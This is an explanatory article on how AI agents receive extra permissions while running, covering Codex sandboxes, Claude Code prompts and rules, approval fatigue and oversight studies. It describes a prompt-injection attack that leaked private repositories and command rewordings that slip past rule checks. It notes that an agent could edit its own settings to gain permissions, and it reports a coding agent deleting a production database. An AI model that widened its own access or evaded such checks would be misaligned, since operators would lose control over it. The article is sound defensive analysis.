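# How a running AI agent is given additional permissions

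## What it means to give a running agent more permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the usual parts as a model, tools, credentials and an objective. A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading a file, running a shell command or sending a request to a web service. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and its inputs, the software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

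A permission is a right to perform a kind of action on a resource, such as reading one server's logs or writing to one code repository. Software outside the model enforces it. A grant occurs when an agent receives a permission it did not have. The operator is the person or team that runs the agent and is responsible for its permissions.

Operators usually set an agent's permissions when they deploy it, but eventually a task needs one that the agent lacks. For example, a maintenance agent might monitor a production service (one that real customers are using) with read-only access, so it can read the service's status and logs but can't change anything. If the service hangs at 3 a.m., the agent needs permission to restart it once, and the people who could grant that permission are probably asleep.

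### What enforces a permission

An instruction in a prompt influences what a model attempts but does not limit what the surrounding software will carry out. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer, that the program, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules. In general, the operating system, the program that runs the agent, or the service the agent calls can enforce permissions.

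A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a container places on the files, network and programs an agent can reach. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in one by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox on a developer's machine blocks network access and typically confines writing to the folder the agent is working in. These limits apply to any command the model produces. Codex enforces them with existing operating-system features: Seatbelt on macOS, and bwrap and seccomp on Linux.

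The program that runs the agent can also check each tool call before executing it. Claude Code compares the call with lists of deny, ask and allow rules, in that order, and applies the first match. An allow rule is a saved instruction that lets matching actions run without asking again. For shell commands, the program checks the text of the command, so it can easily miss a different command with the same effect. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` but does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. The University of Vermont warns in its guide to Claude Code that the agent can open a file with its built-in reading tool or through a shell command such as `cat`, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is worded.

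Services also check permissions themselves. A program presents an access token to a service to show what it may do, and the token's scopes define the actions and resources it covers. In a short code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the service decodes the token, reads its list of scopes, and returns an error if the required one is missing. A reporting agent whose token carries only `data:read` and `analysis:run` therefore cannot write data, regardless of how its operator has configured it.

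These checks run independently, so a new permission has to be granted at the layer that blocked the action. Suppose the maintenance agent's token does not cover restarts. If an engineer clicks "yes" in the agent's own window, the service will still reject the token.

### Why operators cannot list every permission in advance

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no user can completely work out beforehand what permissions an agent will need, because new sub-goals appear during the work, outside conditions change, and the agent replans. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. The user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires permission to write code, and the one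 after that may involve another repository.

A developer can inspect a conventional program to see which files it opens, but there is no comparable way to check a general-purpose agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can compute many different functions, so it stands in for "all possible programs at once". *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), by Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST, includes among its open questions how to establish minimal permissions for an agent whose actions may not be predictable at deployment.

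*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a set of permissions when someone assigns the work. However capable the agent becomes, it cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued. This is an advantage over using one fixed set of permissions for every task, but the software can only account for needs that the task description reveals. "Keep this service healthy" does not reveal that a restart will be necessary on a particular night. Parkinson and colleagues also note that per-task estimates can be too narrow or too broad. Computing permissions this way should make requests for more access rarer, but it is unlikely to eliminate them.

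### Why granting everything at the start is risky

The other remedy is to give the agent every permission it might use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers are tempted to do this because agents are valuable for their flexibility. Doing so goes against the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in 1975, and *SkillScope* (2026) applies it to agents.

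The GitHub assistant shows the risk of the broad choice. According to Parkinson and colleagues, connecting it with a classic personal access token that has the `repo` scope gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, across every repository the user can access. They cite a reported attack on this setup. Someone placed a malicious instruction in a public repository, and the agent that read it then read the user's private repositories and published them. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the model treats text planted in material it reads as an instruction. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented the attack.

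Excess permissions matter even when there is no attacker. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models across 544 scenarios in which 6 of the models chose a more privileged tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

A standing permission is one that an agent holds continuously, whether or not the current task needs it. Under just-in-time access, the agent receives a permission when a task needs it and loses it afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) favours the just-in-time approach. It says that an agent's scope should adjust as the task evolves, and that any escalation should need explicit authorisation instead of following from broad permissions assigned at deployment.

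### Action approvals and grants

Before Claude Code runs a project's test suite, it may prompt the user for approval. Answering "Yes" runs the command once, and the same command can trigger the prompt again later. This is an action approval, which permits one action and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" is a grant. It saves an allow rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository.

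Some permissions expire automatically. In Claude Code, permission to edit files without asking again lasts only until the session ends. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, reports a similar choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the session.

Approving an action and granting a permission each take one keypress in the same dialog, so it is easy to do one while meaning to do the other. After an action approval, somebody still has to consent to the next command, whereas a grant lets every matching command run without anyone checking it. But action approvals repeat, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue).

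### The parts of a grant

Five questions describe any grant, whatever the product. The table applies them to the maintenance agent.

| Part of the grant | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Who asks | The agent, after the service refuses the restart |
| Who decides | An on-call engineer, a second model, or a policy the operator wrote beforehand |
| What enforces it | The platform that hosts the service, by checking the agent's token |
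| What it covers | Restarting that one service |
| When it ends | After one restart, or after a few minutes if no restart happens |

The party that requests a permission should not control whether it is granted. Otherwise, an injected instruction could both request a permission and approve it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the model and everything it has read as potentially adversarial. They trust the component that issues credentials, the resource's own checks, the policy store, and a log that nobody can rewrite.

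A small difference in a rule's wording can greatly change what the rule covers. OpenAI's account includes a rule that lets Codex run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` without approval. `kubectl` is the command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs services across groups of machines, and these three subcommands only display information. The maintenance agent's read-only access could be similar. Widening the rule to all of `kubectl` would solve the 3 a.m. problem, but it would also let the agent delete the service without approval.

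In practice, the end of a grant gets the least attention. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which an agent gives up any extra rights as soon as it completes the action that needed them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that one, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, fell far short of this standard. Users could not revoke its access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the access, but older sessions kept it and could use it when reopened. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, the only permanent remedies were operating-system controls, where available, or uninstalling the app.

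Even when a permission ends promptly, whatever the agent read while it held the permission stays in its context, the text the model works from. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep treating a session as exposed to sensitive data after the access ends, until the system discards the context.

### How permissions grow in deployed systems

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest count of what products do. They reviewed 21 agent systems in production use, along with 26 security plugins and 59 papers. When they took stock in April 2026, 16 of the 21 systems offered scope configuration, in which a person sets boundaries such as permitted folders, tools or network addresses. Fifteen offered runtime approval, in which the agent pauses for a person's decision.

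Wang and colleagues' main finding about grants is that an agent's boundaries widen with use, which they call scope creep. Each "always allow" or session-wide authorisation adds to what the agent can do without asking, and no system in the sample had a principled way of reducing the total again. They name Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Devin among the systems where this occurs. They also connect it with an incident in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. They report that a sandbox configuration had given the agent write access to production resources during a development task. That sounds at least as much like a grant that was too broad from the start as like gradual widening.

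The finding is also narrower than it may appear. Wang and colleagues list some ways to reduce permissions: Cursor's administrator policy, OpenClaw's configuration and, in an appendix, edits to Claude Code's settings. Anthropic's current documentation describes a dialog in which a user can remove a rule while the agent is working, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call. Michael and Roesner found that only 6 out of 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and that commercial agents generally did better. Agents still seem to lack a way to withdraw unused permissions automatically. Wang and colleagues' claim that users rarely shrink boundaries they have expanded is plausible, but they ran no user study.

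The counts come from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they would miss any undisclosed mechanisms. Two researchers independently coded only a fifth of the material. One of them coded the rest, and the other spot-checked it.

### Four measures for comparing designs

A method of granting permissions can stop every attack and still be useless if it also stops most of the agent's work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations should report false denials, user burden and latency alongside the attacks prevented. Wu et al. (2026) take a similar approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comparing permission systems on four measures that cover most of what an operator needs to know: whether the agent completes the required actions, whether the system blocks overreach, the number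 of prompts, and the total time people spend intervening.

Latency is the time from the refusal to the permitted action. It includes making the request, waiting for a decision, delivering the new permission and trying again.

Operator burden is the number of human decisions multiplied by the time each one takes. Twenty 15-second prompts take five minutes, the same as one careful review of that length, although the interruptions may well be more annoying. The total also includes time spent writing a policy in advance, spread over the requests later resolved under it.

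Giving a running agent a new permission is risky if the agent should never have received it, if it is broader than the task requires, or if it outlasts the task. The risk also depends on what the agent can already do. Access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out may each be acceptable alone, but together they make a leak possible.

The breadth and duration of an agent's extra access compound each other, and Parkinson and colleagues suggest combining them in one score. Each minute of extra access would add to the score, with possible weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. On those weights alone, write access to a repository scores 6 if it lasts two minutes and 1,440 if it lasts eight hours. The researchers present the numbers as a way to rank alternatives, not as an estimate of likely damage.

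Credential limits are the scope of the credential an agent receives, its lifetime, and whether someone can revoke it early. Early revocation matters more for a token that works for months than for one that expires within minutes or hours. Some grants produce no credential, only a saved rule or a wider sandbox, but their scope, lifetime, and revocability matter too. For instance, a saved Claude Code rule for a shell command has a definite scope and applies in every later session in the repository unless a user deletes it.

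## Restarting with new rights: Codex sandboxes and cloud environments

The simplest way to give an agent more permissions is to restart it with different settings. Codex is a good example of this method and its limits. OpenAI documents Codex's launch settings in detail, and users can now change some of them without a restart.

### The three sandbox modes

On a developer's computer, Codex runs the model's commands in one of three sandbox modes. Programs that those commands start, such as `git` or a test runner, inherit the same limits. The table is based on OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

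| Mode | What Codex can do | Network |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Read files; edits and commands need approval | Off |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| `danger-full-access` | Run commands with no sandbox restrictions | On |

The workspace is the folder where the user launched Codex, plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. OpenAI recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control, where a developer can easily undo edits, and `read-only` elsewhere.

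A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex stops to ask before going beyond the sandbox. Under the policy `never`, it doesn't ask and does what it can within the sandbox. An overnight job that starts with `read-only` and `never` therefore can't get write access unless someone restarts it or changes its settings.

An operator can widen `workspace-write` one folder at a time by adding writable roots, which are extra folders that Codex may modify. A few paths inside a writable root stay read-only, including `.git` and `.codex`. Without that protection, an agent could edit the project's Codex settings to give itself wider permissions at the next launch.

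An operator who relaunches Codex to let it download one package could accidentally open the whole internet to it. Setting `network_access = true` gives commands unrestricted outbound access. To limit them to particular sites, the operator must also turn on `network_proxy` and list the allowed domains. Turning on `network_proxy` does not grant network access by itself.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, in which a named profile combines file and network rules. A profile can let Codex edit a project but deny it access to every `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Each session uses either a profile or the older modes, not both. Codex normally ignores the default profile if `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file it loads, so an operator could widen that profile, restart, and see no change in Codex's permissions.

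### What changes without a restart

Codex users can avoid many restarts. The table draws on OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, *Codex CLI features* and *Cloud environments*, and on how programs receive environment variables.

| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Switching mode with `/permissions` | From the agent's next action |
| Adding a readable folder with `/sandbox-add-read-dir` (native Windows only) | From the next command in the sandbox |
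| Adding a writable folder with `--add-dir` | When Codex launches or resumes a session |
| Turning on an experimental feature with `/experimental` | After a restart |
| Giving a local tool server a new key in an environment variable | When the server next starts |
| Changing a cloud environment's variables or secrets | When Codex next prepares a container |

The local settings file, `config.toml`, mainly determines how new sessions start, although sessions hosted by Codex's app server can now pick up configuration changes while they run. In the desktop app, turning on full access in the settings only adds it as an option in a menu. Existing chats keep their current mode, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide to permission modes.

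Changing permissions in place is also harder to implement correctly than launching from scratch, because there is more existing state to handle. According to the independent *Codex CLI Guide 2026*, a November 2026 release fixed bugs that dropped existing sandbox restrictions during permission updates and in child threads.

### Why some limits cannot be loosened in place

Codex can switch modes during a session because it applies the sandbox to the commands it starts. The main Codex program runs outside the sandbox, so it can start the next command with different limits.

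The permissions of a command that is already running are harder to change. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap (`bwrap`) to give a program a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp to filter the requests it can make to the kernel (the core of the operating system). In some cases Codex falls back on Landlock, which restricts a process's access to files. A process can add seccomp filters or Landlock rules to itself, but it can't remove those already in force, because malicious code running inside it could then remove them too. Any program the process starts inherits the same restrictions.

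Loosening these limits therefore requires something outside the sandbox to start a new process. Restarting a test run might take seconds, but a restart takes longer when the limits apply to the whole agent. Codex's Linux sandbox doesn't work in some Docker containers, and OpenAI advises operators in those cases to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`. Switching modes in Codex then doesn't change the container's limits, so giving the agent another folder from the host machine generally means recreating the container and restarting Codex.

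New credentials can also require a restart if they are passed as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. If a developer later changes a value in a terminal, a program that is already running keeps its old copy.

This affects local tool servers under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A local MCP server is a separate program on the same machine that commonly reads its key or token from its environment. (Remote servers can use a different authorization process, covered in a later section.) Codex traditionally launches local servers when a session starts. According to *Codex CLI Guide 2026*, some optional servers now start only when the agent first calls one of their tools. A running server keeps the key it started with.

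The operator may be able to restart the server without restarting the agent. Codex's *Commit graph* (Rao, 2026) describes a command that makes active sessions refresh their MCP servers on the next turn.

### A restart, step by step

Suppose the maintenance agent is a Codex session that reaches the production service through a local MCP server, and the server's token only permits reading. The agent needs a token that permits restarting the service. Changing the sandbox mode wouldn't help, because MCP servers have their own controls. An engineer could restart the session as follows.

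1. Let the current action finish, or stop it and note how far it got. The command `/ps` lists background terminals, and `/stop` ends them.
2. Save or commit any work, and copy the session ID from `/status`. Codex keeps the transcript on the local disk.
3. Exit Codex. Put a token that covers restarting this one service in the MCP server's environment.
4. Run `codex resume` with the session ID. If the task also needs another writable folder, add it here with `--add-dir`.
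5. Check the approval policy and writable folders with `/status`. Then have the agent check the state of the service before it changes anything.

According to OpenAI, the resumed session keeps the original transcript, plan history and approvals. It can't recover anything that a stopped program held only in memory, such as a half-finished calculation or a variable set in a shell.

The transcript may also lack the result of the last action. If the session ended before a database migration (a change to the database's structure) returned its result, the resumed model would see only the command and might run it again. Checking the current state first reduces this risk, as does using commands that are safe to repeat.

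Resuming a session can also restore permissions the operator had forgotten about. According to *Codex CLI Guide 2026*, since version 0.172.0 the command `codex exec resume`, which continues a non-interactive run, has restored the saved sandbox permissions and workspace folders unless the operator overrides them. If an operator allowed network access for one installation, resuming the run the next day could restore that access.

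Restoring the transcript also restores any malicious instruction that the agent has read. If an injected instruction failed earlier only because the agent lacked a permission, the restart might supply that permission. Starting a new conversation with a short summary written by the engineer is safer, although the summary will probably leave out some useful details.

### Two-phase cloud environments

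Codex can also run in containers that OpenAI manages. These cloud tasks run in two phases with different permissions. According to OpenAI, Codex first creates a container, copies the repository into it, and runs the operator's setup script, which has internet access and can use secrets such as passwords. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

For example, a setup script can use a password to install libraries from a company's private package registry. The agent can then build and test code with those libraries without receiving the password. The container loses permissions when control passes from a script that a person wrote to a model whose actions are harder to predict.

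Codex removes the secret variables, but this doesn't protect any values that a script has already copied elsewhere. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a setup script that puts a GitHub token into git's global configuration to download private dependencies. Git stores that configuration in an ordinary file, so the token could still be in the container when the agent starts. An offline agent would struggle to send the token anywhere, but that obstacle would disappear if the operator later turned on internet access.

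An agent working offline can't download a library that it discovers it needs. A participant in the same thread, writing during the product's research preview, explains that downloads such as `go mod download` fail in the agent phase because the agent is offline. The operator can add the download to the setup script or allow the agent some internet access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware among the risks of internet access. OpenAI advises allowing only the domains and request methods that the task needs.

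Changing a cloud environment's setup is slower than switching modes on a local machine. Codex caches a prepared container for up to 12 hours, but discards it when someone changes the setup script, environment variables or secrets. On Business and Enterprise plans, all users of an environment share this cache, so one person's change can also delay a colleague's next task.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, in which the operator chooses a network access level and can provide a setup script that runs before the agent starts. For a separate hosted agent service, OpenAI recommends keeping secrets in a vault outside the sandbox, because code the agent writes can read environment variables.

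### Auditing and duration

Restarting Codex with new settings can leave a record. If the operator turns on log export, which is off by default, Codex logs the sandbox and approval policy at the start of each conversation. It also logs whether each tool call's approval came from a person or from the configuration. OpenAI recommends reviewing these logs periodically for changes to the sandbox or approvals.

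Administrators can set limits that a relaunch can't exceed. OpenAI does this for its own staff with a centrally managed file that allows only `read-only` and `workspace-write`. A developer there can restart Codex with another writable folder but not with full access.

The main weakness is that the new permission can last longer than the agent needs it. The maintenance agent needs to restart the service once, but after the relaunch it can use the new token for the rest of the session. The token may also remain valid after the session, until it expires or someone revokes it. For sandbox settings, the operator can choose the duration. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes command-line overrides that apply to a single run, whereas an edit to `config.toml` also affects later sessions.

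Restarting is also slow when nobody is available. At 3 a.m., the service would stay down until an engineer woke up, created a token and relaunched the agent. An operator could automate those steps, but the automation would need a policy for deciding which requests to grant.

### Do restart costs lead operators to grant too much?

If every new permission requires a restart, operators have an incentive to grant extra permissions at launch. There is little evidence about how often they do so. Wang and colleagues criticise boundaries set once at the start of a session, but don't measure how operators respond to them.

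Some of OpenAI's advice and practice is consistent with the claim. OpenAI makes the whole `~/development` folder writable in advance for its own developers, which avoids repeated requests but probably covers more than most tasks need. It also advises users to export the environment variables they expect to use before launching Codex, so that the agent doesn't waste tokens working out its surroundings. But if those variables contain credentials, the programs the agent runs may receive them long before a task needs them, or even if no task does.

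A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, comes closer to showing the incentive in practice. One user considers passing API keys as secrets, which are available only during setup, but finds it easier to make them environment variables, which last for the whole task. Another refuses to put secrets in a model's context and wraps access to services in separate tools instead. These are two people's preferences, so they don't show what most operators do.

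The Replit database deletion doesn't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues took their account of the over-broad sandbox from another report, and they don't suggest that anyone chose that configuration to avoid a restart.

A better test would give operators the same tasks with quick and slow restarts, then compare the permissions they grant at launch. I expect the largest difference in cloud tasks and unattended runs, because in an interactive Codex session, a user who starts with narrow permissions can usually widen them with `/permissions` in a few seconds.

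## Asking the user during the session: Claude Code's permission prompts

A user can decide whether to allow each action when the agent proposes it, instead of widening the agent's permissions in advance. In Manual mode, Claude Code pauses before an action that needs approval and shows the user a prompt.

Manual mode used to be the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Users can switch back to Manual mode at any time.

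### From proposed command to execution

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a JavaScript project, and the model proposes running the tests with `npm test`. Anthropic uses this command in its documentation to illustrate the permission prompt.

1. Claude Code compares the command with its deny, ask and allow rules. It also has a built-in list of commands that only read, such as `ls` and `grep`, which normally run without a prompt.
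2. If `npm test` matches no rule, Claude Code shows a dialog with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and the possible answers. The model writes the description, so the user needs to check the command itself.
3. The user picks an answer.
4. If the user approves, Claude Code runs the command and returns the output to the model.

| Answer | What happens to this command | What changes afterwards |
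|---|---|---|
| Yes | It runs | Nothing, so the same command can prompt again |
| Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *` | It runs | Claude Code saves an allow rule for matching commands |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode (not on every prompt) | It runs | A second model reviews later actions |
| No | It doesn't run | Claude Code saves no rule |

The user can attach a comment to a plain "Yes" or "No". If the user adds a comment to a "No", the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working. A "No" without a comment stops the agent's turn.

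A refusal applies to one action and doesn't create a deny rule, so the agent may later propose another command with the same effect. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115 more, Salerno, Gao and colleagues recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In Claude Code, a user can say which they mean in a comment, but the comment only influences the model. To enforce the wider refusal, the user has to add a deny rule.

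### Where Claude Code saves a rule and how long it lasts

When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves a rule allowing that command to `.claude/settings.local.json` at the root of the git repository. Unlike permission to edit files, the rule does not expire. It also covers sessions started in subfolders.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that developers don't commit this settings file to the repository. One developer's saved approvals therefore don't reach colleagues who download the code. Teams share rules through a separate file, `.claude/settings.json`.

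When the user chooses "don't ask again" for a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. For `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` just reads. Claude Code omits the "don't ask again" option when the prompt can't show everything the option would allow.

### Why `npm test *` is narrow and `python:*` is not

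An asterisk in a shell rule stands for any text, and Claude Code matches everything before it literally. The rule therefore limits what the agent can do only if the words before the asterisk limit what the command can do.

| Allow rule | A command it matches | What the user has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| `npm run lint` | `npm run lint` | One exact command |
| `npm test *` | `npm test -- --verbose` | The project's test script, with any options |
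| `git *` | `git push --force` | Every git command |
| `devbox run *` | `devbox run rm -rf .` | Any command that follows `devbox run` |
| `python:*` | `python -c "..."` | Any Python program |

The rule `npm test *` doesn't match `npm install`. It doesn't approve `npm test && rm -rf build` either, because the deletion needs its own permission.

The rule `python:*`, which means the same as `python *`, allows any command that starts with `python`, so the agent can put an entire program in the command. For example, `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('src')"` deletes the folder `src`. Other Python code could upload a file or start a shell, from which the agent could run any other program. `node:*` is equally broad, since Node runs arbitrary JavaScript.

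A broad allow rule can also undermine narrower deny rules. Anthropic warns that a rule denying access to `.env` doesn't stop a Python script from opening the file. A script could also push commits without triggering a rule against `git push`.

Even the test rule is broader than it looks. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists as its test script, so an agent that can edit the file can change what the approved command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) similarly notes that approving a routine-looking prompt for `python3 setup.py` authorises any code inside the script. The test rule is still safer than `python:*`, because the agent would first have to edit a file, and a reviewer could see that edit.

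The maintenance agent could have a rule that matches only one exact restart command. That rule would be narrow, but it would stay in effect long after the night the service hung. The agent would also still need a token that permits the restart.

### How people use the prompts

Users approved 97% of permission prompts and 61% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, according to usage figures Anthropic published in August 2026. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%.

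Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow rule by hand, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% of users had either bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with hand-made rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of active users have a very broad rule. Either way, many people have given the agent nearly unrestricted use of the shell.

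A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Anthropic advises bypassing them only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines. Some of those sessions may have run in such environments, so the 25% figure does not measure how many sessions were unsafe.

### Why a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness

Careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. For example, five of 1,000 prompts might be for dangerous commands. A reviewer who refuses those five, plus 25 harmless commands that don't suit the task, approves 97% of the prompts. So does a reviewer who approves all five dangerous commands and refuses 30 harmless ones.

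Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It argues that such a high approval rate still suggests many users are approving by reflex, and it takes the lower approval rate for plans as a sign that users check plans more carefully. But users rarely have a reason to refuse a test command, while a plan sets out a whole approach and so gives them more to disagree with. They may also reject a good plan just to adjust one step.

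Ordinary usage data can't show what share of dangerous commands people refuse unless somebody independently identifies the dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew which command was dangerous.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

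Partway through each session of the study, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also gave these commands to the classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

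| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both blocked 137 commands (937 − 800, which matches 143 − 6 from the testers' total). Neither blocked the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

On these figures, a person would add little protection after the classifier. Blocking every command that either one refused would stop 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for the testers too. A person might contribute more in practice, because the testers had been answering routine prompts, and someone who saw only the few doubtful cases might pay more attention.

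Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions got longer, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but fatigue during the session can explain only some of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, perhaps by working faster. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it randomised the timing of the dangerous command.

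### How well the result applies to real work

Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The vendor recorded the answers, which provides some separation from Anthropic, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a dangerous command ran. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers guarding their own production systems might therefore block more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

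Other features of the study could have made the testers' task easier than real work. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete remote branches.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Judging the classifier's 89% therefore also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless commands.

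These limits make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but the classifier probably still blocks more dangerous commands than developers who answer long runs of prompts. To match it, those developers would need to block more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

### Independent evidence of approval fatigue

Surveys also suggest that many developers approve actions without much review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without looking closely. Of these users, 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

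Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of changes, were less likely to skip close review for four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands.

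Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

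Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about changes over time. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. But 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Some users may be saving their attention for riskier prompts, and an overall approval rate would not show this.

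Both surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and neither used a representative sample. They support the claim that inattention is common but can't show how many dangerous commands people miss.

Prompts can also fail when the user is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problems in 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed actions to run without prompting. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and a few reports involved both weaknesses. Reports of problems leave out the occasions when a prompt worked, so these counts don't measure how often review fails.

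### The case for keeping human prompts

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants without software backgrounds approved or denied every action an agent proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the agent's assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. The 18 decisions took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds each.

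That is more than four times the blocking rate in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved. Participants should have refused more than a third of the prompts, so they had a reason to stay alert. In a coding session, a developer may approve dozens of safe commands before a dangerous one appears.

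Reducing the number of prompts didn't improve decisions in the same experiment. A second group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that saw every prompt. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about under those rules. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why the second group blocked less.

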